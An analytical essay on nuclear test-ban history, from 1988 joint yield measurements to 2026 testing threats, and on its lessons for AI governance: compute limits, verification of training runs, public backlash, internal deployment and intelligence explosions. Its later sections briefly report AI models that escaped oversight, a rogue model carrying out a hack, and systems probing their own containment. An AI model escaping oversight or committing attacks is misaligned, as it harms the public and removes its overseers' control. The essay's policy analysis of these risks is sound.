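In 1988 the two governments measured each other's explosions. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. At each test the visitors ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without using seismology. They could then check the seismic formulas against this figure. In 1990 the governments agreed on verification rules based on this work, and the threshold treaty took effect that December, 16 years after Nixon signed it.

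### Protest, Gorbachev and the law of 1992

These joint experiments were possible only under a Soviet leader who would admit foreigners. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests for 18 months, starting in August 1985 on the 40th anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, while the United States continued testing. In 1986 he let a private American group place seismographs near the main Soviet test site.

The American movement had revived by then around a proposal to freeze both sides' nuclear arsenals. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution so full of qualifications that it had no effect, and campaigners turned to a test ban as a more concrete goal. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) describes a petition that gathered more than a million signatures in three months and protests by thousands of people at the Nevada site. In 1986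 the House voted by 234 to 155 to stop paying for tests above one kiloton. It passed similar measures in 1987 and 1988, but the Senate rejected them all.

People in Kazakhstan also began to protest after radioactive gas escaped from an underground test there in February 1989. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a mass movement against the test site. It was called Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet sites. The authorities cancelled many of that year's planned tests, and the republic's president closed the site in August 1991. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test, in the Arctic, in October 1990.

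President George H. W. Bush wanted to continue testing. In 1992 his opponents in Congress proposed a nine-month halt, negotiations for a comprehensive ban, and an end to American tests after 1996. The Senate passed this by 68 to 26. Its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included money for Bush's home state of Texas, and on 2 October Bush reluctantly signed it. The law allowed up to 15 more tests after the nine months, mainly for safety, but Clinton extended the halt and never used them. The last American nuclear test was on 23 September 1992.

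Cortright credits this result to years of activism, though as a former director of SANE he has an interest in saying so. The record in Congress partly supports him, since the sponsors of the 1992 law included Mike Kopetski, a congressman who had joined the Nevada protests. But Congress had refused to stop the tests in the 1980s, when the movement was bigger. Between 1988 and 1992 the Soviet Union collapsed, which removed the main argument for new weapons, and the proposal that campaigners had kept ready then had far fewer opponents.

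The 1992 law prohibited American tests after September 1996, but only until another country carried one out. India did so in May 1998, so the law no longer prevents a president from ordering a test.

### The comprehensive treaty and its monitors

Negotiations for a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in January 1994. France and China each insisted on a final series of tests first, and both finished in 1996. The conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the treaty, objecting that it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, describes this unusual ending.

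The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The five recognised nuclear powers understand this to mean any explosion with a supercritical chain reaction, one that sustains itself and grows. The treaty cannot take effect until it is ratified by 44 named countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Nine of these ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. The US Senate voted it down in 1999.

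Outside those nine, support is nearly universal. The Arms Control Association counts 188 signatories in *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Tonga became the 179th country to ratify in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The CTBTO, based in Vienna, already runs the treaty's monitoring system and is preparing to enforce the treaty.

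The system will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories when complete. In February 2026, 307 of these 337 facilities were certified and working, according to the CTBTO (2026). The stations detect waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The design includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as experts proposed in 1958, but the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes anywhere in the world, a tenth as large as those the 1958 network would have identified. It detected all six North Korean tests.

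Seismologists can do even better near a known test site, because they can compare a new signal with records of earlier explosions there. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites two specialists at Livermore who think this could reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes. But detecting a tremor does not prove what caused it, and the CTBTO cannot send inspectors until the treaty is in force. The organisation is also short of money, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

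### Stockpile stewardship as a second relocation

Critics of the first-step view argue that the tests finally stopped because the nuclear powers no longer needed them. By 1992 the United States had proven designs and data from more than 1,000 explosions. From the mid-1990s it maintained its weapons through stockpile stewardship, a programme for keeping them reliable without nuclear explosions.

Engineers take a sample of warheads apart each year and look for ageing parts. Supercomputers simulate how a bomb with such parts would explode, and scientists check the simulations against records of old tests. They get new data from subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The first took place underground at the Nevada site in 1997. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams squeeze tiny capsules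 of hydrogen fuel to produce fusion on a small scale. The directors of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether the country needs to resume testing.

The political bargain closely resembled that of 1963. When Clinton committed to a ban on nuclear explosions of any size in August 1995, he attached six safeguards, including the stewardship programme, modern laboratories, a basic ability to resume testing and better monitoring. The Joint Chiefs had demanded much the same from Kennedy. Weapons work had moved from the air to shafts and tunnels in 1963, and much of it moved to computers and laboratories in the 1990s.

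But the order of events does not fit the claim that new technology made the ban possible. Congress stopped the tests in 1992, over the government's objections and before the stewardship programme existed, and the laser facility was not complete until 2009. The halt forced the laboratories to develop many of the substitutes. The critics are right about the treaty, however, since Clinton could hardly have offered a permanent ban unless he had persuaded the laboratories that they could manage without tests.

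The move from underground tests to simulations restricted weapon designers more than the earlier move underground. Underground tests let them develop and prove entirely new warheads, while simulations are most reliable for weapons close to those that engineers have already exploded. This restriction is harder on countries with less test data. China has carried out 45 tests, and specialists agreed that renewed American testing would give other countries a chance to catch up, according to Losey (2025), in *Experts*. The United States therefore gains more from the ban than most countries, which makes its recent policy surprising.

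### Threats to resume testing

Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive treaty in October 2023 but remains a signatory. Russian officials presented the withdrawal as a response to the American failure to ratify, and warned that Russia would test if the United States tested.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, and some people thought he was referring to missiles. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the country was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time", but Trump insisted in a television interview that it would test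 as others did. Cortright estimates that preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more. Soon afterwards the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, explained which foreign tests the administration had in mind. He accused Russia of conducting very small supercritical experiments and China of setting off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the explosion by decoupling and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. A colleague said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a single explosion of magnitude 2.75. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests. Russia also denies testing, Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*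 (2026).

The accusation against China is physically plausible. The report's two later magnitude formulas give a yield of 5 to 36 tonnes for a bomb packed into rock, though this is only a rough estimate because the formulas come from much larger explosions. Liang quotes a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. In such a cavity, the real yield could have been about 100 to 1,400 tonnes. According to the same study, tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs.

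None of this proves that a test took place. The CTBTO's network recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart, at estimated positions some 60 kilometres from each other. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that both were well over 100 kilometres from the test site, though such weak signals are hard to locate. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The satellite images in CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* were also inconclusive. The American government may have better evidence that it has not published.

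On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. According to the NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, scientists measured ground movement, sound waves, electromagnetic signals and the spread of tracer gases and other substances. The experiment, which involved no nuclear explosion, addressed the problem Albert Latter raised in 1958, and the United States and China are now considering a similar remedy. The two governments had been holding quiet talks about China's growing arsenal and suspected nuclear tests, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). By October the Americans were pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear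 site visits* (2026).

In September, Russia's foreign ministry expressed particular alarm at American statements about starting preparations for tests, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). On 15 November, Russian representative Mikhail Ulyanov said that Moscow was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). North Korea's test of September 2017 is still the last nuclear explosion that any country has acknowledged.

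### Step or substitute

Whether the partial treaty was a step towards a comprehensive ban or a substitute for one depends first on whether a comprehensive ban was attainable in 1963. By July it almost certainly wasn't, because Khrushchev refused inspections and the Joint Chiefs had influence in the Senate. But the partial treaty would look much more like a substitute if Soviet records showed that in the spring Khrushchev would have accepted five inspections, the number Kennedy had privately approved.

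It is hard to say whether the partial treaty sped up or delayed a comprehensive one. The best evidence of delay comes from the late 1970s. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a comprehensive ban from 1977 to 1980. Moscow accepted seismic stations on its territory and a form of voluntary inspection, so verification was no longer the main obstacle. But the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore warned President Jimmy Carter that weapons would become unreliable without tests, and the Pentagon agreed. Carter's support for the ban weakened, and the talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The laboratories had kept their staff and influence partly because of the promises made in 1963, while Carter had no mass movement supporting him.

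Even without the partial treaty, Carter might have faced the same opposition from the weapons laboratories, with more fallout as well. Continued atmospheric tests would have kept people angry, which might have produced a comprehensive ban sooner. The French case suggests otherwise, because protest against France's atmospheric tests only moved them underground. The 1963 treaty's commitment to seek an end to all tests also helped non-nuclear countries demand a comprehensive ban in return for extending the NPT, though they might have done so without it.

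The partial treaty probably delayed a comprehensive ban somewhat in the United States during the 1960s and 1970s, and helped a little to bring one about in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War seems to have mattered much more than either effect, because it made the nuclear powers willing to stop testing.

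## What the case implies for restrictions on AI

Researchers who study how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on nuclear history, but seldom on the protests against fallout. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI. They cover the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The review has no category for public protest, although a backlash against AI is now under way and American legislators are responding to it.

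Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software with many civilian uses, that private companies develop it, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts, help people anticipate what is likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is most useful as a warning, though a single case cannot show how often the same outcome will follow.

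### How writers on AI use the test bans

One argument against an indefinite pause in AI development is that temporary bans tend to become permanent. People who make this argument sometimes cite the 1958 moratorium as a pause in atmospheric testing that the 1963 treaty turned into law. The history only partly supports this. The moratorium collapsed in September 1961, and the heaviest atmospheric testing in history followed. The 1963 treaty has lasted, but it allows underground tests, which the moratorium had also covered.

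The moratorium is better evidence for another worry, that developers will prepare during a pause and quickly make up the lost progress afterwards. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb the day after announcing that it would resume testing, so it had clearly prepared during the halt.

The Cuban missile crisis can only have hastened the 1963 treaty, because it came four years after test-ban negotiations began and eight years after Castle Bravo. The Option Space, a newsletter that has examined when disasters lead to international agreements, overstates the crisis's role by treating the treaty as a response to it, but is right to treat the treaty as "scaffolding" for later accords such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

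Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a lesson from the bargaining over inspections in early 1963. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's judgment.

Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest AI training runs in advance. Training is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and for the most advanced models it takes thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would need to know how those chips are connected and what they are running, and could learn military and commercial secrets from this. A government that fears spying will limit what inspectors see. This leaves more doubt about cheating, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more inspection. Better analytical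 software does not break the cycle, because it also extracts more secrets from what the inspectors collect.

Khrushchev's secrecy and the Joint Chiefs' suspicions reinforced each other in much this way. But the American estimates of Soviet earthquakes were also badly wrong, and they went uncorrected because the work behind them was secret. This strengthens the case for Daley's proposal that scientists from both sides test monitoring methods together before governments settle their positions. Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades on the monitoring system for a comprehensive ban, though Daley admits that two decades would be too long for AI.

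Daley calls the comparison "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements depended on each side being able to destroy the other. A country that expects a lasting monopoly on powerful AI has less reason to accept limits.

### The 150-kiloton precedent

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. The book is accompanied online by a draft treaty to prevent this, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a closely related version as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

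Both versions mention the 1963 treaty only in a footnote. MIRI's version instead cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for states accepting numerical limits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author of the proposal says such precedents are evidence that states have done similar things "to some extent", not that the proposed treaty would be normal.

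The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free of both. It would also ban any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so the time they would need to reach the limit is:

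10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

Anyone who cheated while staying below the limit on chips would therefore have to run those chips at full speed for two years to train one forbidden model.

MIRI's limit would be far stricter than the 150-kiloton one, which designers could partly get round by testing large bombs at reduced yield. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the agreement, estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the permitted computation. They cite other precedents for limits set below existing practice, such as the 1922 naval treaty that made the great powers scrap warships.

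Small training runs could still help AI developers advance, as reduced-yield tests helped bomb designers. Better methods get more capability out of the same computation, and researchers can look for them in small experiments. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, an unmonitored run of 10^22 operations would in under seven years match what a run at the limit achieves today. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into better methods as well, although the test bans never restricted research into weapons design.

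Supporters of a limit also disagree about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which name a level of computation above which training would be illegal. The lowest is 10^24 operations and the highest is 10^27, a thousand times as much. The negotiators in 1959 disagreed about whether a network could identify tests of 5 kilotons or only of 20, but they knew what a bomb of either size could do, whereas nobody knows how much training would make an AI system dangerous.

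### An argument from displacement

The 1963 treaty also suggests an argument about what a backlash against AI might achieve. It has five premises:

1. The backlash fixes on the harm that people can see.
2. A rule can remove that harm without stopping development.
3. Developers accept such a rule because it costs them little.
4. Public pressure then fades.
5. Development goes on, and it carries the larger risk.

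If all five are true, a successful campaign could use up the political support needed to restrict development itself. This would be displacement, in which a restricted activity continues in a place or form that the restriction does not cover. The common warning that a ban would drive AI research "underground" refers instead to secret, illegal work. Nuclear tests moved underground legally, and Congress funded the American ones.

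### What the backlash is about

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, give the industry a physical presence that people can object to. Gradient Flow's *Why data centers became the face of the AI backlash* treats them as the main symbol of public discontent. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* predicted that the public would demand protection from consumer harms and unfair competition. This fits the premise that people react to what they can see.

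Different kinds of events changed minds in Washington in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift from April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Before then, the Trump administration had dismissed for months the idea that AI threatened national security. In July, members of the House introduced a "kill switch" bill after a rogue model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI carried out a hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

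In September a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders to complain about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models", so their concerns already extended beyond the products that people use. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, they called the risks from the most advanced systems catastrophic and "plausibly existential".

Writers on AI use the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger plain to the public or to governments. Such an event is likely to lead to restraint only if people attribute it to AI and it turns them against further development. Attribution was easy in 1954 because Japanese scientists could analyse the ash from the Lucky Dragon, but an engineered disease might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it.

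Even a clear warning can increase support for the technology. A country that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack may decide that it needs better AI to defend itself. Similarly, the new Soviet tests in September 1961 made Americans much keener on testing.

Worry about catastrophe does not seem to displace worry about immediate harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. A rule that dealt only with immediate harms might therefore satisfy fewer people than the 1963 treaty did.

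### Whether a rule can separate harm from development

Weapons designers could keep testing without fallout because the rock around an underground explosion contained the debris, and cables carried the data to the surface. Some of the harm from AI can likewise be separated from what developers learn by building it. A company can keep a chatbot away from children, or withhold a model that is too good at writing malicious software, and still learn a great deal by training and testing it. A rule on release would address these harms much as the ban on atmospheric tests addressed fallout.

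In AI, the counterpart of underground testing is a company's internal use of its own systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to deploy the world's most advanced systems internally first, and consider this a key source of both benefits and risks. A rule that applies only on release would not cover this use. Internal use may also speed up AI development more than underground testing sped up weapons development, because a model can help to build its successor.

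But AI is harder to contain than debris, because a system may be able to look for weaknesses in its own containment. The campaigners' letter to the Senate mentions models that escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. These incidents resemble venting, but engineers reduced venting by burying bombs more carefully and studying the rock. An AI system could also cause visible harm before it is released.

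Data centres do not fit the premise well either. Their neighbours may object to the noise or the demand for electricity, but the data centres are also where AI development happens. A moratorium on new ones would slow training if it applied everywhere, but if only one state adopted it, companies could build in another and train as much as before.

The people most worried about superintelligence think that its main harm cannot be separated from development, because the danger comes from what a system can do and so exists as soon as the system does. This is why Scher and colleagues want to limit training instead of release.

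### What developers would accept

The weapons laboratories lost no customers when tests moved underground. AI companies need sales and investment, so a rule that keeps a model off the market takes away income they expected. This gives them a stronger reason to oppose restrictions on release than the Joint Chiefs had to oppose the treaty. A long block on release would also slow development, because a company needs money for its next training run. A short delay would matter much less, and the company could use the model in its own research in the meantime.

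A company might shelve a model because it does badly in alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, and then release a newer model two months later. The public would never use the first model, but development would hardly have paused. Shelving the first model would affect development only if the failed tests changed how the company prepared the newer one.

The conditions that developers attach to a rule can matter as much as the rule. The Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 treaty in return for a promise of continued underground testing. In American AI policy the closest equivalent is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but that their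 draft would also override state AI laws. Bullock considered an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for AI safety so far, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping pre-emption.

Not all AI developers want the weakest possible rules. Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The weapons laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s made no comparable proposal, though individual scientists such as Bethe and Sakharov supported an end to testing.

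### Whether the pressure would fade

American interest in nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, although détente probably contributed more to this than the end of fallout. The premise that a first AI rule would cause a similar collapse is hard to test because Congress has not yet passed a major law on the most advanced systems.

During 2026 the proposals became more ambitious. The July kill-switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By December legislators were proposing licences for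 advanced models and limits on how fast the models' capabilities grow.

AI may also hold the public's attention for longer than nuclear testing did. Platformer describes the public's early wonder at chatbots turning into "anger, anxiety, and organized opposition". The 1963 treaty dealt with one harm that had one cause, while people blame AI for many things, from lost jobs to new data centres, so no single rule would remove all the reasons for opposing it.

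But a broad backlash can be weak. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that the industry puts organised pressure on AI rules before, during and after they pass, while public pressure is disjointed. Marches and data-centre moratoriums have so far not won safeguards for the most advanced models. If a law addressed the most widely shared complaints, people who worry about superintelligence might end up like the test-ban campaigners after 1963, with their main demand unmet and far fewer allies.

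### Bills that go beyond release

The final premise, that risky development would continue, depends on what legislators restrict. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals in Congress in early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which the journalists call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The table also includes a package of California bills, reported in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), and the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

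| Proposal | Status | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in Congress | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
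| California package | Introduced on 7 December 2026 | A temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans |
| MIRI agreement | Researchers' draft | A ban on training above 10^24 operations, and limits on research |

The MONITOR Act most resembles the 1963 treaty because it would control the release of models to the public. A company could still train a model and use it internally while waiting for approval. The SAFE AI Act would reach further into development, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. California's moratorium would apply to a kind of development, whether or not a company released the results.

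These proposals count against the displacement argument, since some legislators are already trying to restrict development. But negotiators also discussed a comprehensive test ban from 1958 to 1963. They dropped it because it was the hardest option to verify and the one the military most disliked. If AI legislation followed the same course, legislators would require approval before release but drop the limits on capability growth.

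### Hidden training and buried tests

A limit on AI development is only as effective as the means of detecting violations, and a secret training run should in some respects be easier to detect than a secret nuclear test. An underground explosion is over almost at once, and its seismic signal can resemble an earthquake's. A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and it produces evidence before the model is finished. Few factories can make the chips, which helps governments track them.

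*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews how states have monitored nuclear treaties, including the test bans. According to Hatz, it concludes that verifying AI agreements could be manageable if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

In other respects, restrictions on AI are harder to verify. A multi-kiloton explosion under a test site has few innocent explanations, but a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one running existing models for customers. Inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing, and this is the information most likely to reveal a company's or an army's secrets. Developers might also split a training run across several companies or countries. Some models now give better answers when they get more computing time after training, so their capabilities can improve without a new training run for inspectors to detect.

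Better training methods are a little like decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, since both reduce the signal that a given achievement produces. But a country cheating on a test ban had to excavate a new cavity at great expense, whereas any developer who learns of a better training method can use it.

Late detection would also matter more for AI than it did for nuclear tests. A government that discovered a secret nuclear test had usually lost little, because its rival still had to turn the results into weapons. A trained model is ready to use, and its owner can copy it. Daley argues that detection after training provides information but no warning, and therefore wants monitoring during training.

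### Whether a backlash would stop an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could lead to AI well beyond human abilities within months or a few years. Some people expect a public backlash to prevent it. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues for this by citing the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. No deaths have been conclusively linked to the accident, but the resulting regulation made new American reactors too expensive to build.

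The Option Space reports that the United States approved no new commercial reactors between 1979 and 2012, but the government continued to explode nuclear weapons under Nevada until 1992. Opponents could stop reactors by making them unprofitable, whereas the weapons programme did not have to make a profit and could be justified on grounds of national security. AI companies are commercial, so they are vulnerable in the same way as reactor builders. If governments came to regard advanced AI as essential to their security, they might protect its development as they protected underground tests.

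A backlash could also come too late. Governments took more than four years after Castle Bravo to begin the moratorium and nine to sign a treaty. American legislators have responded to AI incidents much faster, but so far they have introduced bills without passing them into law. An intelligence explosion that took only months could be over before a ban came into force.

The public might not notice it in time, either. The work would run on a company's own computers, perhaps with models that outsiders had never used. Unless a system escaped or an employee spoke out, the public would see nothing comparable to the ash that fell on the Lucky Dragon. A rule on release would do little to stop the process, because a company could run the whole loop before releasing anything.

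Stopping in one country would probably not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. In the 1950s most Americans opposed a one-sided halt to nuclear testing but supported a mutual one. A campaign against self-improving AI could meet the same objection, and would be better able to answer it by calling for an agreement with China from the start.

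The moratorium is the most encouraging part of the nuclear record for people who hope a public backlash would lead to restrictions on AI. Public opinion, mostly abroad, helped persuade three governments to stop every kind of test, including those that produced no fallout, and the halt lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. A pause of that length could be valuable in a field that changes as quickly as AI. But the moratorium began only when each government saw an advantage in stopping, and it ended when the Soviet Union no longer saw one.

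The case therefore gives little support to the claim that a backlash would by itself halt an intelligence explosion. It suggests a halt would need rules covering work inside companies, a way to verify compliance, and rival governments that also wanted to stop. California's proposed moratorium on self-improving AI would cover work inside companies, but a company could still try to move the work to another state or country.
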